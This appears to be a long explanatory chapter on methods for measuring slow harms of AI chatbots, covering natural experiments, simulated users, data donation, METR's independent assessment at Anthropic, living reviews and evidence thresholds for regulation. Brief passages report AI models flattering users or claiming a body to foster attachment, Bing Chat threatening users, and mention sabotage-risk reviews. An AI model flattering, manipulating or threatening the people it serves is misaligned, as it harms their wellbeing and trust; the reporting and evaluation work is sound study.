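A natural experiment is an event outside researchers' control that changes some people's access to AI but not others'. A company may release a product in one country before another, withdraw a model or suffer an outage. A government may set a minimum age. Studying these events can save time because the follow-up period may already have passed. If a chatbot reached one country a year before its neighbour, and both countries were already surveying loneliness, researchers could study a year of use now.

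The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences. Suppose one country bars under-18s from companion chatbots and a similar country does not. Surveys of 16- and 17-year-olds give these invented loneliness scores:

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the restriction | 4.2 | 4.3 | +0.1 |
| Country without it | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 |

Teenagers' loneliness rose by 0.1 points in the country with the restriction and by 0.2 points in the other, a difference of −0.1 points (0.1 − 0.2). Comparing loneliness before and after the restriction in the first country alone would suggest that it had failed. If a quarter of the teenagers there had used these chatbots, all of those users stopped, and nobody else was affected, the restriction reduced loneliness among former users by 0.4 points (0.1 ÷ 0.25).

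The calculation assumes that loneliness would have followed parallel trends in the two countries without the restriction. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have stayed so. If the restriction is an age limit, researchers can also compare a country's 17-year-olds with its 18-year-olds, who should be alike in most other respects.

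In 2023, OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority acted against it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of software developers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose over the same period, so the four-week ban provided only about two days of useful evidence on life without ChatGPT.

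In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a staggered release, in which a company gave 5,172 customer-support agents access to an AI assistant at different times. Access raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. During outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions, agents who had been using it still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from it rather than lost their skills. Outages are an easy way to test for deskilling because they show what people can do when the AI is suddenly gone. However, customer support involves many routine problems, so the result may not apply to cancer specialists.

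Rapid change makes the parallel-trends assumption harder to defend. If a company releases a warmer chatbot in only one of the two countries between the surveys, researchers can't separate the chatbot's effect from the restriction's.

People also move to other products. If 40% of the teenagers who quit the chatbot in the example switched to another that affected them in the same way, only 15% of all teenagers stopped using such chatbots. The reduction per person who stopped would be 0.67 points (0.1 ÷ 0.15) instead of 0.4. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they used rather than rely only on what the law allowed.

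Losing a chatbot can also cause distress of its own, so its effects are not simply the reverse of gaining one. A user who is miserable in the week after her companion chatbot disappears may be missing it, and her misery is poor evidence that it had been good for her. Researchers would have to wait until the distress passed to estimate the effect of living without it.

Researchers can also miss slow harm in a staggered release if they choose the wrong comparison. For example, a chatbot might raise loneliness by 0.05 points for every month of use and reach one country in January and another in July. From July to December, loneliness would rise by 0.3 points in both countries, so comparing them over those months would show no effect. Comparing them from January to June, when only the first country had the chatbot, would show the full 0.3 points. Researchers should therefore compare new users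 with people who don't yet have the product.

Statistical adjustment cannot always make up for the lack of random assignment. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month randomised experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, on how many adverts to play. Researchers tried to recover its long-term results with non-randomised methods, including some that track the same people and adjust for fixed differences between them. The estimates were often biased and sometimes in the wrong direction. A sudden ban may give a cleaner comparison than ordinary differences between listeners, but researchers seldom have a randomised result to check it against.

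### Simulated users

Researchers can also have one AI model play the user while another plays the assistant. This lets them simulate months of conversation in a short time and study crises without putting anyone at risk. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test how a chatbot with memory supports someone before and after a mental health crisis.

Volunteers donated at least six months of their chatbot history, and the researchers used 22 of these histories, with a median of 364 conversations each. A language model sorted the conversations by topic, extracted facts about each person's life, and combined those facts into a series of stages. The researchers then added each person's habits of speech, and varied tone and health knowledge to produce 72 versions of each person, or 1,584 in all.

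Each version had 60 conversations with the assistant. In most runs, the researchers inserted a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety after the thirtieth conversation. Control runs had no crisis. Running each version nine times produced 14,256 simulations.

The assistant rarely gave clearly unproductive advice, but after a crisis it often recommended next steps before the user was ready, especially when recovery had stalled. It also frequently left out support that clinicians would expect, such as following up later. An evaluator who judged each reply separately could easily miss both faults.

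These findings are about the assistant. The simulation could not have shown whether the assistant's advice slowed anyone's recovery, because the researchers set the course of recovery themselves. They gave the simulated user a 50% chance of a script in which she improved and a 20% chance of one in which she stalled. The 14,256 simulations also cover only 22 people, so they are weak evidence of how common any problem is.

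Min and colleagues checked whether the simulated messages were realistic. Reviewers read a mixture of real and simulated messages without knowing that some were real, and judged 88.0% of the real ones and 87.9% of the simulated ones to be faithful to the person's profile. This is good evidence that individual messages were plausible, but it does not show that a real person would have changed in the same way over 60 conversations.

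Long simulations tend to drift away from real life. In *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), simulated people fell into repetitive routines even when the instructions asked for variety, and they finished months-long research projects in days. They also tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when told to consider setbacks. A simulation with that bias would understate harm, because its users would make up with friends and recover from bad weeks more often than real people do.

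Gong and colleagues reduced the optimism by generating several possible outcomes, from good to bad, and picking one at random. In a 60-day test, their system repeated itself less than four simpler systems did and produced more events that built on earlier ones. But with random picking, the software determines how often things go wrong. The researchers say their scores measure whether the simulated life is coherent, not whether it resembles a real person's life.

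Mitchell and colleagues point out that simulated users also can't reveal a harm absent from their training data. A language model imitates behaviour that people have written about. Before anyone had described delusions that developed over months of chatbot use, a simulated user would have been unlikely to develop one. Now that newspapers have covered such cases, a simulated user may act one out because the model has learned the story. Researchers couldn't learn from either result how real users respond. Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated people can be stereotypes of the groups they are meant to represent.

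Researchers can measure the error in simulated answers when they have human results for comparison. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats a simulated answer as a surrogate for a human one. In a test on past experiments from the media site Upworthy, the model's raw answers recovered only 39% of the effect on people, although adjusting them with human data closed the gap. The paper concludes that the necessary assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful, as with a new product that no human has tried.

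When researchers use simulated users to estimate long-term effects, the simulated early answers stand in for real people's early answers, which stand in for the late outcome. The errors from these two surrogates multiply. In the earlier example, the four-week trial captured 40% of the true effect on loneliness. If simulated users showed only 80% of the rise in dependence that real people did, the estimate would capture 32% of the true effect (0.8 × 0.4).

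### Checking early estimates against a long study

The four methods suit different tasks:

| Method | How soon it can give an answer | What has to be true | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate outcomes | Weeks, if an earlier cohort exists | The early measurements capture every route to harm, and the old link still holds | Comparing similar versions of one product |
| Overlapping age groups | Two years for six years of childhood | Children born in different years develop alike | Differences between ages |
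| Natural experiments | As soon as the data are available, if the event is far enough in the past | The groups would otherwise have changed in parallel | Effects of access in real life |
| Simulated users | Days | The model behaves as people would | Finding faults in a chatbot's behaviour |

If a suitable event exists, a natural experiment is probably the best of the four methods for testing whether using a chatbot for a year makes people lonelier, because it measures loneliness in real people. Otherwise, the next choice is a surrogate index based on a recent cohort. Simulated users can suggest what to look for, but they don't provide evidence of how many people are lonely. Agreement between two methods is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness. For example, a surrogate index and a natural experiment that both use data from 2024 could both be wrong about a chatbot released in 2026.

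Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even for companies that run thousands of short ones. Just a few long experiments show how well a surrogate predicts long-term effects. Building a surrogate index from experiments alone takes more of them, at least one for each early measurement in the index.

A long study is worth continuing even after the company has replaced the model, because its result also tests the prediction method. Suppose the team publishes its prediction of 0.2 points after four weeks and continues the trial with both groups for the full year. If the measured effect is 0.5 points, the index misses something. The team can search the data for what it missed, perhaps fewer evenings with friends, and measure that at four weeks in the next trial. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of two points, about 700 people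 per group would give an 80% chance of distinguishing an effect of 0.5 from the predicted 0.2.

The team should publish the prediction before the late results arrive, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. It should also continue the study when the early results are unremarkable, stopping only for safety. If it followed up only striking early results, it would never learn how often harm appears later when the early results showed no effect.

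The long study also keeps the index up to date. If a new group joins every three months, as in a platform trial, the latest group with both early and late outcomes will always have started 12 to 15 months ago. Its data will still be several model versions behind, but without such a study, a team would have to use whatever cohort someone last happened to fund.

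## Sharing data and keeping reviews current

A team that can't wait a year to follow its own cohort may be able to use another group's data. If that group has already followed chatbot users for twelve months, the new team can skip most of the fundraising, recruitment and follow-up in the hypothetical 36-month schedule. If permission takes two months and analysis takes three, it would have a preprint in five months.

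Sharing can't supply data that nobody has collected. If a company extended its chatbot's memory in September, no dataset can contain a year of use with the new memory by October. American Institutes for Research's *AIR Launches the AI Century Study* (2026) announces an extreme case, a 100-year study that will return to the same families at regular intervals, starting with the first children to grow up with AI. The institute plans to publish findings as the study proceeds, so outsiders could soon learn how the children are doing at school, but they will have to wait 20 years to learn how a ten-year-old's use of AI relates to her career at 30.

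### What a shared dataset should contain

Mitchell and colleagues point out that most collections of chatbot conversations consist of single sessions. To study harm that develops slowly, researchers need conversations from the same people over months, together with measures of how those people are doing.

| Part | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A random code that stays the same across conversations and surveys | Seeing which individuals changed |
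| Time | The date and time of every message | Measuring gaps between conversations and matching them to updates |
| Model version | The product, the model name shown, and the memory and other settings | Separating one version's users from another's |
| Outcomes | Loneliness, dependence and time with friends, at the start and every three months | Linking use to later changes |
| Consent | What each person agreed to, and any later withdrawal | Knowing which analyses are permitted |
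| Release schedule | The date and number of each past and planned release | Planning ahead and repeating an analysis on the same data |

Without the personal code, the team can mistake a change in who uses the chatbot for a change in how users are doing. For example, if the loneliest users quit, the average loneliness score falls even though nobody has become less lonely. The team should also keep surveying people who quit, because the chatbot may have left them better or worse off.

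Consent needs more care in a long study than in a single survey. A woman who agrees to share her chats in January doesn't know she will write about a miscarriage in June. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants review and change their choices as the study goes on. Dynamic consent doesn't protect the other people they write about, such as a sister whose illness comes up in a chat.

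A regular release schedule limits how old data are when they are released. If a team runs a year-long study and releases everything six months after it ends, the earliest conversations are 18 months old by then. If the team instead releases data every quarter, taking three months to remove identifying details, each batch is three to six months old at release.

### Five routes to data

| Route | Selection bias | Age of the data | Privacy risk | Dependence on the company |
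|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public collections | Only people who used a particular website | Often years | High, because anyone can search the text | Low |
| Data donation | Only people willing to share their chats | Up to the day of donation | High, but researchers can restrict access | Low, if users can download their own records |
| Companies' published totals | Only current users of one product | Weeks to months | Low | High, because the company decides what to count |
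| Legal access | Only users of services the law covers | Depends on how long approval takes | Moderate | Moderate, because the company can contest a request |
| Researchers inside a company | Depends on what the company opens to them | Days to weeks | Moderate | High |

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are the best-known public collections of chatbot conversations. The WildChat team offered people free use of OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from 2023 with 25 models, mostly from a website where people could try and compare them. Visitors to such sites are probably more technical than the average chatbot user, and people who talk to a companion chatbot every night have little reason to go there. Neither team surveyed people about their well-being over time, so researchers can't use the collections to find out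 whether anyone became lonelier.

Old conversations can still help test new models. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, for messages that might lead a chatbot to encourage attachment, for example by flattering the user or claiming to have a body. They kept 322 real opening messages, created 647 more by rewriting others, and sent them all to 26 recent models. Researchers can send the users' messages to any model, but this works best with opening messages, because users wrote later ones in response to ChatGPT's replies.

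Grok 4.7 had the lowest violation rate, breaking the researchers' rules in 13.8% of checks. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose messages likely to cause problems, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model would break the rules in ordinary conversations.

### Data donation

In data donation, users give researchers copies of their AI conversations or usage records. Many chatbots let users download their history, so a donor can provide a year of conversations in an afternoon without the company's approval. Min and colleagues built their simulated users from 22 such histories.

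When people donate their chatbot histories, researchers get conversations sooner but still have to wait for data on outcomes. If nobody measured a donor's loneliness a year ago, researchers have only her memory of it or whatever she told the chatbot. She may also have deleted the conversations that embarrassed her most.

People who donate their chat histories can differ greatly from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10,000 users depend on it heavily. If 2% of those users and 5% of the others donate, researchers receive 20 histories from dependent users and 450 from the rest. They would estimate that 4.3% of users are dependent (20 ÷ 470) instead of 10%. Asking ten times as many users would not correct this error if the donation rates stayed the same.

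A better approach is to survey a random sample of the population and then ask everyone in it to donate their usage histories. Researchers can compare the survey answers of people who donate with the answers of people who refuse. If heavy users are less likely to donate, researchers can give more weight to the histories of the heavy users who did. This weighting can't correct for differences that the survey didn't measure.

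### Protecting people in the data

Removing names isn't enough to make a conversation anonymous. A message that mentions a small town, a rare illness and a job at the local school could identify its writer to a neighbour. Once conversations are published online, nobody can recall the copies. It is safer to keep them on a secure server, let approved researchers run their analyses there, and check the results before releasing them.

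Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves her device. In a simple version, researchers ask each user whether she would struggle to stop using the chatbot, and her device flips a coin. If it lands heads, the device sends her true answer; if tails, it sends a random yes or no. If 10% of users would truthfully say yes, about 30% of the answers will be yes (0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50%). Researchers can work backwards to the true rate, (30% − 25%) ÷ 0.5 = 10%, but can't be sure of any one person's true answer.

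If the true rate is 10%, this method needs about nine times as many people as asking directly to reach the same precision. The noise it adds also makes it hard to see whether a particular person is getting worse, which longitudinal studies often need to measure.

### Totals that companies publish

Published totals, such as OpenAI's weekly estimates of users in crisis, carry little privacy risk and cover far more people than any data donation campaign. But researchers can't recalculate the totals using a different definition of harm or connect them to later outcomes.

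They often can't tell whether a problem lasts, either. If 0.15% of a million weekly users show heightened attachment in every week for six months, that could be the same 1,500 people throughout or 39,000 different people for one week each (1,500 × 26). A company could resolve this without releasing any conversations by publishing how many of the users it flagged one month were flagged again the next. It should also publish the denominator, the model version and the classifier's error rates.

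### What Article 40 covers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from companies to study systemic risks in the EU, including serious harm to people's mental well-being. Researchers apply through a national regulator and must show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.

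Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A stand-alone chatbot is therefore not covered just because it is popular. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but researchers can't use Article 40 until the Commission designates the service. If the Commission designates a chatbot as a search engine, the company might argue that personal conversations, such as those about a breakup, are not searches.

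Researchers have a stronger claim to data about a chatbot inside a designated social network, such as Instagram or X, because the network's features can contribute to the risks it must assess. The article doesn't cover companion apps with too few users for designation, no matter how dependent those users become.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Researchers inside a company can see recent data that no outsider could collect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most prominent example so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. It received test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal forecasts, and interviews with staff.

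METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising. It published this on 5 November, a week after the assessment ended, whereas the laboratory-novice trial took 180 days to appear as a preprint.

Access to internal data also let METR check Anthropic's public statements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR compared the company's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development.

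Readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's findings. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

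Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat reports that he argued that publishing exactly what was causing the speedup would give competitors "a roadmap" and worsen the risks that concerned METR.

That is a serious reason to withhold some details, but the redactions matter more here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another expert with the same data might have reached a different estimate. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". The magazine also notes that OpenAI has released richer data, which showed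 only a small increase in its own models' rate of progress. The redactions make it harder to tell whether the difference is between the companies or between the analyses.

Cotra (2026) had made a related argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing in a personal capacity although she works at METR. She argued that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, and that it is too early to talk of auditors while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. An auditor can check a company's accounts against accepted rules, but METR had to decide for itself how to interpret what it saw.

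### Who controls the access

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. It also disclosed possible conflicts of interest. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined, and that METR has since begun requiring recusal in such cases. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time. These disclosures help, but METR still depends on the company's cooperation for access.

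Anthropic has since formalised part of the arrangement. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, because it can't publish everything itself. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
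- Those at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- At the third level, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, with publication rights like those at the second level.

A company's right to refuse publication can distort the record even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten assessments find a problem and ten don't. If the company approves all ten reassuring reports but only five of the others, readers will see problems in a third of the published reports instead of half. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this, but readers would struggle to find out if it had.

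NDTV also reports that customer data remain off limits even to METR. METR can therefore use its access to study AI development, but not whether customers are becoming lonelier. Studying loneliness would require a company to let independent researchers analyse consenting users' conversations and survey the same users months later. The researchers should be free to publish without approval, and a second outside team should check any evidence that the public can't see. The company could also agree to lift commercial redactions after a year or two, when the information would be less useful to competitors.

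### Why different scales don't mix

Researchers may be unable to combine two studies, even with full access to both datasets, because the studies may measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues cite separate questionnaires for compulsive chatbot use, unhealthy emotional attachment and behavioural dependency, and a paper might report any of these as "dependence". But someone can feel deeply attached to a chatbot she uses for ten minutes a day, while someone else uses one compulsively without liking it much.

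Researchers often divide each result by the standard deviation of its scale, which puts the results in the same units but doesn't make them measure the same thing. If a chatbot raises attachment by 0.4 standard deviations in one study and leaves compulsive use unchanged in another, the average of 0.2 isn't the effect on either outcome. The standard deviation also depends on who took part. A half-point rise is 0.5 standard deviations in a varied group whose standard deviation is one point, but 1 standard deviation in a more uniform group whose standard deviation is half a point.

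A small set of shared questions solves much of this. Every team asks perhaps four questions with the same wording, answer options and time frame, then adds whatever longer scale it prefers. For dependence, the shared question might be how often in the past two weeks a person tried to use the chatbot less and failed.

Suppose two trials find increases of 0.16 and 0.18 points on the core questions, each with a margin of error of 0.20. Neither result is statistically significant alone, but the pooled increase of 0.17 is, because its margin of error is about 0.14. Pooling assumes that the two chatbots have similar effects, so the teams should also report the results separately. Because participants answer both the core questions and the longer scale, researchers can also estimate how the two scores are related.

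Short questionnaires are less precise, which is a reason to keep the longer scale as well. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If a 20-question scale has a reliability of 0.90, four similar questions would have one of about 0.64, and a trial that relied on them would need about 40% more participants.

The core also has to work outside the countries where psychologists developed it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that existing measures have a Western bias. A question about turning to a chatbot instead of friends may mean something different to a person who usually confides in family. Teams should test translations on small groups before they agree on the wording, since later changes would break the comparison with earlier data.

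Researchers still need questionnaires to measure loneliness, because people can be lonely without telling a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues regard an AI model's estimates of loneliness from conversations as weak approximations that apply only in particular contexts.

### How a living review works

Common measures make new results easier to add to a living review, a summary of research that its authors search again and revise on a fixed schedule. An ordinary review starts to age on the day of its last search. A living review on chatbots and loneliness could work like this:

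1. Search schedule. On the first Monday of each month, the reviewers run the same search of journals and preprint sites. They record the date and how many papers they found, even if they add none.
2. Inclusion rule. Before the first search, they decide to include any study that follows people for at least four weeks, measures loneliness and states when people used which product. They apply the rule without regard to the result, and mark preprints as unreviewed.
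3. Update trigger. They revise the conclusions when a new study could change them or reports serious harm, and at least every six months.
4. Version record. Each edition has a number, the date of the last search and a list of what changed. Earlier editions stay online.
5. Retirement. The reviewers close the review when the product has gone, the answer is no longer in doubt or the money runs out. They put the closing date at the top so that nobody mistakes it for a current summary.

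Suppose the current edition estimates that chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, with a range from 0.01 to 0.19. A new trial of the same size finds no effect. Together they give an estimate of 0.05, with a range from −0.01 to 0.11. The evidence no longer clearly shows harm, so the reviewers should publish a new edition instead of waiting for the six-month deadline. If the new trial tested a much newer chatbot, they should also show the two results side by side, because the average may not be accurate for either chatbot.

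A version record lets readers see why a conclusion changed. METR (2026) kept a small one when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the report's 11 February and 3 March versions, and each review includes an appendix listing the differences between the two reviews.

### Key Updates to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has some features of a living review. Between the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, the team published two shorter Key Updates. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Policymakers therefore received news on the fastest-moving subjects two to four months before the next full report.

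The Key Updates are closer to interim reports than to the five-step process above. Experts choose which developments to cover, so if a Key Update leaves out companion chatbots, readers can't tell whether the evidence stayed the same or nobody searched for it. A short list of the subjects searched, with dates and the words "no change" where appropriate, would make this clear.

### The AI Psychological Research Coalition

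The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new group, hopes to coordinate research on AI and mental health. Its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) announces a common agenda to address AI's psychological harms, following a meeting of psychologists and civil society leaders at the University of North Carolina on 19 and 20 October. In *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health*, an NPR report from the same week, Chatterjee (2026) says that lawyers, parents and advocacy groups attended the conference.

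Advocacy groups can help researchers reach affected families and notice harms that a university team might miss. Some may also want a particular law or court ruling, and an agenda about "harms" could lead members to overlook studies that find benefits or no effect. These risks are a reason to separate the Coalition's research from the campaigning, though they don't show that the research is wrong. The researchers could agree on core questions and inclusion rules before seeing any results, publish null findings, and state who funded each study and what those funders campaign for.

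### Labelling findings with systems and dates

A sentence such as "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" will sound current long after the models have changed. A label with the systems and dates prevents this. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, it might read:

| Part of the label | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it completed the three core tasks |
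| People | Adults with little laboratory experience, in Massachusetts |
| Systems | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August |
| Dates of use | 26 June to 22 August 2025 |
| Comparison | The internet without AI |
| Check again when | A new system makes far fewer errors in laboratory advice, or after one year |

METR already labels some of its work in this way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states at the top that the assessment window was 16 February to 16 March. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from "July 15th models" were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

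METR published that finding 113 days after the date given in it, 15 July. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to the dates in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without the date, a reader in November could easily have thought "low" described those models too.

### When a finding carries over to a new version

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) treat "temporal validity" as one of six properties that evidence needs before an organisation can rely on it. They argue that organisations must keep renewing their evidence about a system while they use it. Their framework is conceptual and does not specify how quickly confidence in a particular finding should fall.

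A single expiry date for all findings would not work well because some go out of date much faster than others. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, xAI's Grok models went from breaking 67.3% of the checks to 13.8% in 19 months, so a warning about an old Grok model could be badly out of date. Anthropic's Claude Opus models barely changed between February and September 2026, from 30.8% to 28.6%, and a February warning about them was still roughly right in September.

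Researchers can state in advance which changes to AI models should leave a finding valid. For example, in its 2025 pilot risk report, which METR reviewed, Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. For a study of users, the scope should depend on what caused the effect.

Take a trial in which a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives compared with a neutral one. On an automated test of sycophancy from 0 to 100, the two chatbots scored 70 and 30. Reviewers could treat new versions as follows:

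| New version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Scores 65, with no other relevant change | Carry the finding over |
| Scores 65 but now remembers past conversations | Expect some harm, but treat its size as unknown |
| Scores 25 | Do not apply the warning about sycophancy |
| Scores 95 | Run a new trial, because the score is outside the range tested |

Kirk and colleagues found that a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot produced more attachment than the most relationship-seeking one, so a score of 95 doesn't necessarily mean greater harm. A version that scores 25 might still cause other harms, such as taking up evenings that people would have spent with friends.

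Reviewers should repeat this check after each major update and on the date in the label. If they can't find out what changed, they should mark the finding as "not confirmed for the current version". They should keep expired findings in the review, because a clinic treating someone who used the old chatbot for a year still needs to know how it affected users.

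## Deciding when the evidence is enough to act

A regulator who reads "not confirmed for the current version" beside a warning about a chatbot still has to decide what to do about that chatbot. Leaving it alone is also a decision, and may be the right one. The evidence dilemma is easier to handle if the regulator writes down five things before choosing:

1. The harm. "Teenagers who confide in a chatbot every night become lonelier over a year" is a claim that researchers can check. "Chatbots are bad for children" is not.
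2. The available actions. Between doing nothing and a ban, there are usually warnings, time limits, safer default settings and duties to collect data.
3. The cost of each error. The regulator could restrict a harmless product or leave a harmful one alone.
4. What a further study could change. If every plausible result would lead to the same action, there is no reason to delay that action until the study ends.
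5. The date for review, with the results that would tighten the measure or end it.

### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a product has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm a year, and a precaution imposes a burden of 10 units a year. The units put money, distress and lost time on one scale. A study will show in two years whether the harm is real.

If the regulator waits, the expected harm is 0.20 × 100 × 2 = 40 units. The precaution would cost 10 × 2 = 20 units over the same period. If it prevents all the harm, acting now is the cheaper choice, even though the product is probably harmless. The regulator can also work out how likely the harm must be for the precaution to pay for itself:

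break-even probability = yearly cost of the precaution ÷ (yearly harm × share of harm prevented)

This is 10 ÷ 100 = 10% if the precaution prevents all the harm, and 10 ÷ 50 = 20% if it prevents half.

Nobody will know that the probability is exactly 20%, but advisers can agree on the precaution without agreeing on a number. If one estimates 15% and another 40%, both estimates are above a break-even of 10%. It is harder to put loneliness and lost homework help on the same scale. Any number written down may be inaccurate, but other people can then challenge it.

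The answer can change if the precaution removes benefits or is hard to reverse:

| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precaution prevents all the harm | 20 | 40 | Act |
| It prevents half the harm | 40 | 40 | Equal |
| It prevents all the harm but removes benefits worth 15 a year | 50 | 40 | Wait |
| It prevents all the harm but must stay for eight years after the study | 84 | 40 | Wait |
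| As above, and two years of harm would leave lasting damage worth 300 | 84 | 100 | Act |

In the third row, the precaution really costs 25 units a year, so the break-even probability rises to 25%. In the fourth, there is an 80% chance that the study clears the product but the useless rule stays in force for eight more years, which adds 0.80 × 10 × 8 = 64 units to the original 20. Acting now would remain cheaper only if the regulator could lift the rule within two and a half years of the result. In the last row, the harm is also hard to reverse, so waiting costs 0.20 × (200 + 300) = 100 units.

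### Whether to wait for another study

Return to the precaution that prevents all the harm, with its break-even of 10%. Two trials are possible. A four-week trial has a 30% chance of detecting this slow harm if it exists, and a year-long trial has an 80% chance. Each has a 5% chance of finding harm in a harmless product. The regulator starts from a probability of 20% and updates it:

| Trial | Probability of harm if the trial finds none | Probability if it finds harm |
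|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 16% | 60% |
| One year | 5% | 80% |

About 16% of the four-week trial's reassuring results would come from harmful products: (0.20 × 0.70) ÷ (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95). Because 16% is still above the break-even, the trial can't change the decision, however quickly the researchers finish it. The year-long trial can, because a result of no harm would justify lifting the precaution. If the precaution prevented only half the harm, the break-even would be 20%, and a reassuring result from the four-week trial would also justify lifting it.

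The regulator should therefore act now and start the year-long trial at the same time. But if the precaution covers everyone at once, researchers will have no comparison group. Introducing it in some places before others, in a random order, would preserve one.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at future catastrophic risks from AI, and wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the veto as one of several calls for evidence-based AI policy. Another is a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argue that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy".

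The fourth row of the table above shows why that is reasonable. A costly rule that lawmakers can't easily undo should need more evidence than an inexpensive one that they can easily undo. Governments can accept this argument and still act. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, and supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to encourage testing before release and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith.

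Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours inaction because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for technology companies or accepted funding from them. Harms that are new or slow leave little evidence, so a government that waits for proof will tend to neglect them. It may also postpone disclosure rules that could have provided that proof.

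Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, like a ban on certain food ingredients. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a rule on nutrition labels. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU fully met the goal of requiring reports on systems' use and effects after release.

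The invented example supports a reporting duty on cost. If the duty costs one unit a year and delivers the study's answer in one year instead of two, it saves an expected 0.80 × 10 = 8 units of needless precaution. But it doesn't guarantee a useful answer, because a company could file detailed documents every year without ever asking users whether they were lonely.

Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that such rules burden developers. They reply that leading companies have already promised to take the most demanding steps, but this is less persuasive for small companies, which have made no such promises. The second is that process rules lead to overreach. They reply that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. However, policymakers can misread information. For example, they might misread a rising count of crisis referrals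 if they saw it without the number of users.

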